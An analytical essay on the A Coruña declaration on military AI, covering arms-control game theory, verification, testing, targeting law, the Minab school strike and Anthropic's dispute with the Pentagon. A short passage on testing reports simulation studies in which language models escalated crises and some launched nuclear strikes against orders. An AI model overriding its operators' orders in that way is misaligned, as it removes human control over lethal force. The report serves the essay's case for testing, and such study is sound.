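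*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of dilemmas for testing AI models, includes a scenario closer to REAIM's subject, in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival over drones that can kill without human confirmation. Verifiable limits on both sides would keep them roughly equal, but the best outcome for the minister is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limits. The scenario assumes these payoffs, so it illustrates the dilemma but doesn't show that real ministers face it.

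### Repeating the game

Rival states deal with each other for decades, so they can punish cheating. Suppose they play the same game every year, and each shows restraint until it detects a breach, then arms permanently. Let q be the chance of detecting a breach in any one year, and let δ be the value a government places today on a point next year.

A state that cheats this year gains T − R, or 2 points. With probability q its rival notices, and from next year both get P instead of R, which costs the cheater R − P, also 2 points, every year. In today's terms that loss adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

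qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P)).

| Chance of detecting a breach each year (q) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 |

For a government with a δ of 0.7, permanent restraint is worth 10 points in total. Cheating is worth 7.3 points if its rival is certain to notice, but 12.4 if the rival has only a one-in-five chance of noticing each year. The government would therefore keep an agreement in the first case and break it in the second, even if its values and its opinion of its rival were the same in both. This is why verification matters so much to arms control.

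S does not appear in the formula because the victim's losses don't change the cheater's temptation, but those losses do affect whether a state will risk restraint at all. If one undetected breach could win a war, the victim might never get the chance to punish it.

The formula also does not account for false alarms. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that Germany and Britain began the Second World War by bombing only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A more forgiving rule, such as retaliating once and then returning to restraint, would survive more accidents but deter cheating less. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which he found that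 reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war and that "unilateral restraint is rare".

Detection must also come early enough to be useful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and one six months behind it. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, because both countries' computing power keeps growing. Monitoring therefore has to become tighter and costlier, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The scenario is illustrative and concerns frontier models, not weapons. But a state that relied on a limit on autonomous drones would have the same problem if its rival could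 lift the limit faster than the state could respond.

### Why software is hard to verify

Cold War inspectors could identify banned missiles with instruments, but no comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

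Lamberth and Scharre point out that software can't be seen from outside a weapon and can be changed quickly once inspectors have left. A weapon could pass an annual inspection every year and run different code for the rest of the year. In the repeated game, q could therefore be close to zero even with inspectors on site.

They also discuss four ways round the problem:

- Inspectors could install devices that monitor the software continuously, or states could build the permitted code into hardware. But a routine update on the eve of a conflict might then look like a breach.
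- States could limit what is visible from outside, for instance by banning all small armed drones and not just the autonomous ones. Since Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed systems a year, few armies would now agree to that.
- States could regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how an uncrewed ship acts near other vessels. This would not work for software inside a headquarters.
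- States could restrict the specialised chips that AI needs, which works better for training large models than for running them afterwards.

Fujimoto and Benz favour monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. They suspect that computing power tracks risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. The approach would work better for large models that advise commanders than for drones. According to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Ukrainian company supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone, and nobody could count such modules the way inspectors count missiles.

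CSET's *AI Verification* describes a narrower idea, the "verification zone". Inspectors would check only the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as the part that fires the weapon, and the owner could keep the rest secret. This could confirm that a drone can't fire until a person presses a button, but not whether the person had six seconds or ten minutes to decide, which is the main worry with decision support systems.

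Better technology might not be enough, because inspections also reveal secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this problem reinforces itself in agreements on frontier AI. A government that fears espionage restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and critics in the other country use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections. A similar dispute arose in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than findings from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

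Agreements to limit AI are probably least likely for nuclear command systems, which states guard more closely than almost anything else. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) considers such agreements unlikely because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

But states do make promises that nobody checks. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all. They regard these agreements as fragile, and their count doesn't show whether states kept them. But it suggests that governments often see some benefit in a shared rule without inspections. One possible reason is that their situation is not always a prisoner's dilemma.

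### The assurance game

In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, mutual restraint is each side's best outcome. Suppose a state gets 5 if both sides restrain, 3 if it alone arms, 1 if both arm and 0 if it alone restrains. Each state then does better by matching its rival, because restraining yields 5 rather than 3 if the rival restrains, and arming yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival arms. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do.

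Suppose a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p. Restraint is then worth 5p on average, and arming is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is at least as good as arming when p is at least one third. A state that put the chance at 40 per cent would expect 2 points from restraint and 1.8 from arming, so it should choose restraint even though it thought its rival would probably arm.

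Talking is more useful here than in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side wants to exploit the other, so published policies and exchanges between officers can raise p above one third without software inspections.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be an assurance game, in which a rational state would prefer that nobody built it. They argue that a technology powerful enough to give the winner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour racing assume, would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished. It would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, they add, and could let a few people overthrow democracy in the winning country. They use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the probability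 that the rival also restrains itself is more than one ninth.

This argument doesn't extend to most military AI. Better software for spotting lorries, for example, will not bring down a government or provoke a pre-emptive war, and an army would want to be the only side with it.

Nuclear early warning is a better fit. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the report and declared a false alarm. It later turned out that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. The United States was at least as lucky as the Soviet Union that a sceptical person was in charge. Fujimoto and Benz, who retell the episode, suggest that each country might sensibly insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. But a government that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack might still automate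 its response to save time, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

### Sorting the declaration's paragraphs

No single game-theory model fits Pathways to Action. *GT-HarmBench* treats adopting safe practices as a stag hunt and setting standards as a coordination problem, where the parties mainly need to make the same choice. Some of the declaration's items are easier still, because a careful state gains from them whatever its rivals do.

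| Items in the declaration | Closest game | Does acting alone pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, training, data protection and audit trails | No dilemma | Usually, if the delay is short |
| Risk assessments and legal reviews | Mostly no dilemma | Usually, since they can prevent an expensive mistake |
| Shared understandings of what AI does | Coordination | No, others must use the same terms |
| Crisis communication | Assurance | No, the other side must answer and be believed |
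| Sharing policies and review methods; visits to facilities | Mild prisoner's dilemma | Perhaps not, but states may withhold what harms their security |
| Human judgement in decision support | Depends on the time available | Yes for planned strikes, less clearly when seconds count |

The table omits the clearest prisoner's dilemmas because the text doesn't contain them. No paragraph sets a minimum time for a decision or prohibits any level of autonomy. A rule that a person must approve every shot could cause a navy to lose a ship if several missiles approached at once, and a rival that ignored the rule would have an advantage. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) avoids this problem by recommending only that human involvement be appropriate to the circumstances, and it lists a system's benefits among the factors to consider. Most of its recommendations match the aim that Horowitz and Kahn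 set for such efforts, which is to reduce the risks "without constraining states from using this important technology".

### What testing costs and what it prevents

Testing belongs in the "no dilemma" row only if the failures it prevents would do more harm than the delay, and that depends on how long a tool stays useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untested targeting tool works 60 per cent of the time, and that three months of testing and repairs would raise this to 90 per cent. After nine months, both options would have given 5.4 months of useful work, because the tested tool would have been in use for only six months. Over two years, the tested tool would give 18.9 months of useful work and the untested one 14.4. But if the enemy finds a way to defeat the tool after six months, the army that skipped the tests gets 3.6 months of useful work and the army that ran them gets 2.7.

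Drone warfare can resemble the six-month case, and *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) makes the strongest argument that Western caution is a military disadvantage there. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. The makers of Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000, respond to problems at the front within weeks. Open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, often on equipment worth millions. Ruzic also cites articles in the Chinese army's newspaper on "dissipative warfare", which he interprets as a plan to act faster than Western armed forces can complete their reviews.

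This evidence is good on speed but weaker on testing. Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 per cent for the Lancet, and Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often the weapon fails. The Lancet is also cheap, simple and in mass production, which would be advantages even if its makers tested it thoroughly. A Western programme that takes ten years spends much of that time on requirements, budgets and contracts. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, of which testing is one. He notes that replacing the US Army's fitness test, which involved no AI, took 12 years.

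The evidence that autonomy brings an advantage is stronger. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes were still imprecise. When jamming cuts the radio link, one technique in use keeps the drone flying towards a target its pilot has already chosen. Militaries could keep this benefit under a rule that a person must choose the target, but not under one that required a live link until impact.

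AI has also made targeting much faster. According to Steckler, an American official said the number of targets rose from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000 with the Maven system's image recognition, and to 5,000 once Maven included Anthropic's Claude model. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the figures are comparable, the software could process far more targets than the armed forces attacked, and spending a few extra minutes checking each fixed target would have put them at little disadvantage. Steckler adds that the speed did not bring strategic success. Speed can also multiply mistakes, as in the strike on a school in Minab, which Wan and colleagues link to out-of-date data in Maven.

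Systems that have not faced realistic tests often disappoint. Steckler reports that expensive American technologies struggled early in the war in Ukraine, and that some of their makers succeeded only after developing and testing them at the front. The best object-recognition models small enough to run on drones perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. US Marines once evaded an AI surveillance camera with simple tricks such as posing as trees or hiding in cardboard boxes.

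Large language models have their own failures. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises and all tended to escalate. They also describe a 2025 study in which some of 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes against orders. All these models are now out of date, and a simulation is not a war. The studies therefore don't show what current models would do, but they are a reason to test those models before giving them a military role.

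Ruzic and Steckler disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Ruzic wants controlled battlefield experiments with allies and would keep ethical checks on rapid prototypes. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than eliminate it, because soldiers won't use a system they don't trust. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" scheme, which since July 2025 has invited foreign manufacturers to try out their weapons in combat, is also a form of testing. Both support shorter and more realistic tests, which paragraph 15 of the declaration would allow. The delays and failures are not a good reason to skip tests, except perhaps for cheap weapons that soon become obsolete, and even then civilians and the army's own soldiers bear much of the risk.

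### Is there an arms race?

The prisoner's dilemma is often used to explain arms races, in which each side builds up its forces because the other is doing so. In a 2021 article for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre argued that competition in military AI doesn't meet the traditional definition of an arms race, though it still carries risks. In a podcast interview with Rodriguez, he called it an "adoption competition" and put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. On this view, the outcome depends on which armed forces learn to use the technology well. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* objects to the arms race metaphor because AI is not a weapon and it is unclear how anyone would measure who is ahead.

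Spending may understate the rivalry, since software is cheap compared with warships and private companies pay for much of the research. Scharre worries that competition will push armed forces into using AI before it is safe, and that risk doesn't depend on large budgets. But if the competition is mainly about adoption, then training and testing can help an army compete even though they slow deployment, because an army whose operators know when to distrust their software has adopted it better than one that only bought it first.

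Brekelmans' prisoner's dilemma analogy is therefore right about hard limits on speed and autonomy, where a state that restrained itself alone could lose battles and could hardly check whether its rival had done the same. But it is misleading about most of Pathways to Action. The Dutch government endorsed the declaration on the first day without waiting for Russia or China, which would have been strange if the whole text were a prisoner's dilemma. That fits Brekelmans' second remark better than his first, though it is only weak evidence of how the Dutch see the payoffs, because endorsement has few downsides.

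The analogy could also do some harm. In an assurance game, a government that believes its rivals see a prisoner's dilemma will expect them to arm. If it therefore puts the probability of their restraint below one third, it will arm too, and both sides will get the bad outcome of a prisoner's dilemma.

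## Are existing law and national rules enough?

All sides in the debate over the A Coruña declaration accept that the law of armed conflict applies to military AI, but they disagree about whether that law and each military's own rules are enough. Russia considers existing law sufficient, and American diplomats have made a similar case for their own country's policies. The states that endorsed the declaration think armed forces also need practical guidance, such as how to test a system or what an operator should check before approving a target. Other governments and campaigners want new binding law.

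The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, 23 days after the summit closed, and that war is a hard test for all of these views. American forces used AI to help choose targets on a very large scale, and on the first day a missile strike on a primary school in Minab killed about 120 children.

### What the law requires in an attack

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. China and most of the A Coruña endorsers have joined it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it. Its basic rules still bind both countries as customary law, meaning practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required.

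Suppose software proposes striking a building that it identifies as a naval headquarters. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A headquarters qualifies, but a school does not unless the enemy is using it for military purposes. If there is doubt, the protocol requires the attacker to presume the building is civilian. Under the rule of proportionality, even a strike on a real headquarters is unlawful if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive relative to the military advantage.

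The third rule, precautions in attack, matters most for AI. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. "Feasible" roughly means practicable in the circumstances. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest mistake isn't automatically a violation.

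The duty to verify applies to each target separately. If a tool were right 98 per cent of the time, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets would be wrong, and its average accuracy would not excuse failing to check those 20. But the law sets no minimum time for a check and no maximum age for a photograph. This vagueness matters more with AI, which can propose targets faster than people can verify them. A commander could then say that longer checks were not feasible, even though the shortage of time came from the decision to attack so many targets at once.

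### How a legal review works

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A military lawyer usually begins by checking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one treaty bans blinding lasers. The lawyer then considers whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. The result may be approval, rejection, or approval with conditions, such as a requirement to use a loitering munition only where there are no civilian radars.

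States don't have to publish these reviews or show them to anyone. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but the Pentagon has required its own reviews since 1974.

Decision support software may escape review because it does not fire anything. A ministry could argue that the software is more like a map, which is not reviewed, than a missile. One could counter that software influencing which buildings an air force strikes is part of that force's method of warfare. Many participants in the UNIDIR consultations wanted such software to be reviewed, though as a purchasing safeguard and not as an interpretation of Article 36.

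Even if a review took place, it might not find much. A lawyer who assumes that an officer will carefully consider every proposal would probably approve the tool. The serious risks appear only when the lawyer looks at how many proposals the officer receives, how old the data behind them is and what happens when the officer is in a hurry. Those conditions and the software can both change long after the review.

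### Directive 3000.09 and the British rules

The most important American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its official text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders must also use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

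The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most of these weapons twice, before development and before fielding. It does not ban them or require a person to approve every shot. Some defensive systems are exempt from review, including those that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast for people to handle, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the directive works, because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies it to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

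The Pentagon is now rewriting the directive. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered it to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to carry out yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, and the department does not seem to have published one since. One of the memorandum's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks to American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

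The directive covers weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to software that recommends targets from a headquarters. Even if officials counted such software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would not normally need the senior review, because a person selects the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the definitions in the existing directive, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

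British rules are broader in this respect. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, not just in weapons. It requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the organisation and to have its ethical risks assessed. The ministry also said in 2022 that it opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". As a party to the protocol, the United Kingdom must also carry out Article 36 reviews.

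Each department can rewrite its own directive, because neither country's directive is an act of the legislature. That makes the rules easier to keep current, but also easier to relax. The rules American officers follow today under Directive 3000.09 may be quite different in a year.

### Maven and the first day of the war

Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

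O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, an average of one every 86 seconds. Operators may have had longer than that to check each target, since many teams worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared some targets before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

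Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude model did within the system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly in wording, because a point of interest can become a target once an analyst accepts it.

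### What happened in Minab

According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and those buildings were a lawful target. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that the school had been there for several years and had its own website. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

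There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The administration has not formally accepted responsibility. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, but Iranian state media have reported higher figures.

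The explanation for the strike comes mainly from anonymous officials, who broadly agree that the intelligence was out of date. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes a note by an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The note never reached the people choosing targets, because the systems holding the information were not connected.

CNN's sources made a more serious allegation, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

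AI's share of the blame is in dispute. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as causes. The headline of Erfan's newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), goes further by naming only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision, but that is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

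Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but nobody has published evidence of a malfunction. Both accounts could be true, because a program can work as designed and still present an old database entry so efficiently that nobody goes back to check it.

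Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, made a point similar to O'Connor's. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. People can also make them without AI, as in 1988, when the overwhelmed crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

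### An inquiry without a published result

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it. An American official told CNN the delay was due to further examination of failures that went back years. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

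The military normally assesses a strike in three stages, ending with a detailed review of all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and called its absence unprecedented for such a high-profile strike. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. According to passages quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission thought that American forces had aimed at the building without establishing that it was a school, which it considered reckless and "beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the United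 States did not answer the mission's requests for information. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that the outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

### Would the declaration have made a difference?

An American endorsement on 5 February would hardly have changed targeting procedures by 28 February, so a fairer test is whether the declaration's practices would have prevented the strike if American forces had already been following them.

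| Paragraph | Practice | Relevance to Minab |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Comply with international law | Adds nothing to existing duties |
| 12 | Software supports human judgement | A person may well have decided, but on old information |
| 13 | Training in a system's limits | Could have reduced misplaced trust, if that was a cause |
| 14 | Risk assessments, updated as conditions change | Might have identified the danger of attacking so many targets in a day |
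| 15 | Testing for defined uses | Useful if testers included outdated entries |
| 16 | Legal reviews | May not cover Maven |
| 17 | Data protection | Mainly concerns tampering and leaks |
| 18 | Audit trails and incident reporting | Could show investigators who saw which warning |
| 19 | Operational procedures and interface design | The best chance of preventing the strike |
| 20 | Clear chains of command; after-action reviews | Could help to assign responsibility and prevent a repeat |

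Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause of the strike, yet the declaration surprisingly has no provision for states to keep their target data up to date. Paragraph 17 covers data integrity, but its examples are poisoning and manipulation. A record that was accurate until someone opened a school at the site is a different and very ordinary problem.

Paragraph 19 could still have helped. For instance, a procedure might block any target whose latest image is more than a year old until an analyst looks at a new one. If CNN's sources are right, a warning was not enough, so the system would have needed a block that only a named officer could override. Commanders in a rush could override that too, but an officer who had to sign for the override might have asked for a new image first.

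In one respect, Minab supports the view that existing law is adequate. The duty to verify targets was already clear, so a new rule against bombing schools would have added nothing. The military reportedly failed to follow the law and its own procedures. Commanders who ignored built-in warnings might also have ignored a checklist from A Coruña.

But the case gives less support to the view that national rules are enough. The United States had warnings in its targeting platform, a standard procedure for reviewing strikes and long experience of weapons law. These did not prevent the strike, and the public still does not know why. The directive that American officials cite most often mainly covered a different kind of system.

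More specific practices could also make the legal duty easier to apply. If armed forces generally rechecked old targets before striking them, a commander would find it harder to argue that rechecking was not feasible. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. The declaration's invitation to write requirements into procurement could help, but it would have to mention old data to address the problem in Minab.

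### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

If lawfulness is the only standard, it matters who may add further limits. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether a supplier could add them. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

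Hegseth's January strategy required AI contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

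Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk.

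On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the September ruling, which stands for now, gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

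The appeals court's ruling concerns procurement law and doesn't establish what limits military AI should have. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the country fights. It also has reason to worry about a supplier that could restrict a model during an operation. But the department both uses the technology and writes many of the rules that apply to it. Fully autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and the main American safeguard on them is the directive that the department is now revising.

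"Any lawful use" also doesn't settle whether a product is fit for a given use, which testing under paragraph 15 of the declaration is meant to determine. A general-purpose model might be good at summarising reports and bad at choosing targets, though both uses could be lawful. A developer's limits on use may reflect its political views, its knowledge of the product's weaknesses, or both. A government that rejects those limits would need to find the weaknesses itself, so it has good reason to keep its own testing strong.

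## Do voluntary declarations change military practice when the largest powers stay out?

Endorsing Pathways to Action creates no legal duty, so the text can only affect armed forces indirectly. Officials might copy its recommendations into doctrine and purchasing rules. Companies might adapt their products to governments that ask for test records or audit trails. Diplomats might reuse its wording in a later resolution or treaty. Allies and voters might also criticize the practices of a state that stays out.

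Earlier agreements give some idea of how often such agreements change military practice. But the United States backed all three non-binding agreements in the table, so they are an imperfect guide to a declaration it did not back.

| | Montreux Document, 2008 | Explosive weapons declaration, 2022 | Anti-satellite test pledges, from 2022 | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | None | None | Binding |
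| Supporters | About 60 states | More than 80 | Almost 40 | More than 160 at its height |
| United States | In | In | Made the first pledge | Out |
| China | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Russia | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Clearest change | Standards in security contracts | None measurable yet | A UN resolution with the same pledge | Over 55 million stockpiled mines destroyed |

### Security contractors

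In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. A year later, a group of states including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Iraq completed the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the ICRC had initiated. It restates the law that applies to private military companies and adds about 70 good practices, many of them for governments that hire such companies.

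The document affected practice mainly through contracts. Companies, governments and campaigners used it as the basis for a code of conduct in 2010. An auditable American standard followed in 2012, and the Pentagon began requiring its security contractors to meet it. Switzerland passed a law requiring Swiss-based companies that provide security abroad to join the code.

The standards for private security companies that followed the Montreux Document are the best precedent for the purchasing rules in the A Coruña declaration. But Congress had ordered the Pentagon, the industry's most important customer, to set standards, so some of the change would have happened without Montreux. Nobody kept a reliable count of abuses, so it is hard to tell whether guards behaved better. Russia's Wagner Group fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries for clients that did not require audits.

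### Explosive weapons and anti-satellite tests

The governments that endorsed a declaration in Dublin in 2022 promised to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas, "as appropriate", when they expect harm to civilians. They have held follow-up conferences, but there is no measurable drop in harm. Recorded civilian deaths from explosive weapons rose sharply in 2023, largely because of the war in Gaza. Israel had not endorsed the declaration, so the rise is weak evidence of whether the endorsers kept their word.

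The Pentagon published its own plan to reduce civilian harm three months before the Dublin declaration, but in 2025 it moved to cut the offices that carried out the plan. Strong evidence indicates that the missile that hit the school in Minab in 2026 was American, and the United States was still an endorser of the declaration at the time. If a great power's endorsement guarantees so little, its absence from the A Coruña list may also matter less than it seems.

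The anti-satellite pledges are a better example of diplomats reusing a text. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The United States promised the following April not to carry out such tests, and almost 40 governments made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make it too, by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against.

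No country carried out another destructive anti-satellite test in the three years after Russia's. That is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and the Indian one of 2019, when there was no pledge. Only four countries have ever carried out such a test, and of those only the United States has pledged to stop. A breach would also be obvious because radar can track the debris, whereas radar cannot detect whether an army has skipped operator training.

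### The Mine Ban Treaty and a closer precedent

The Mine Ban Treaty had a large effect even though the United States, China and Russia never joined. Its members destroyed their stockpiles, and the number of countries producing anti-personnel mines fell from about 50 to about a dozen. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

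The treaty may have influenced the United States too. American forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and Presidents Obama and Biden both brought policy closer to the treaty. But the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. President Trump loosened the policy in 2020, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which is a member. If these decisions risked damage to the country's reputation, that did not stop American presidents when they saw a military need. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine and seems undeterred by the stigma.

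Even a binding treaty can lose members when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it. Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and its conduct led Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to withdraw. They gave the required six months' notice in 2025 and had all left by the end of February 2026.

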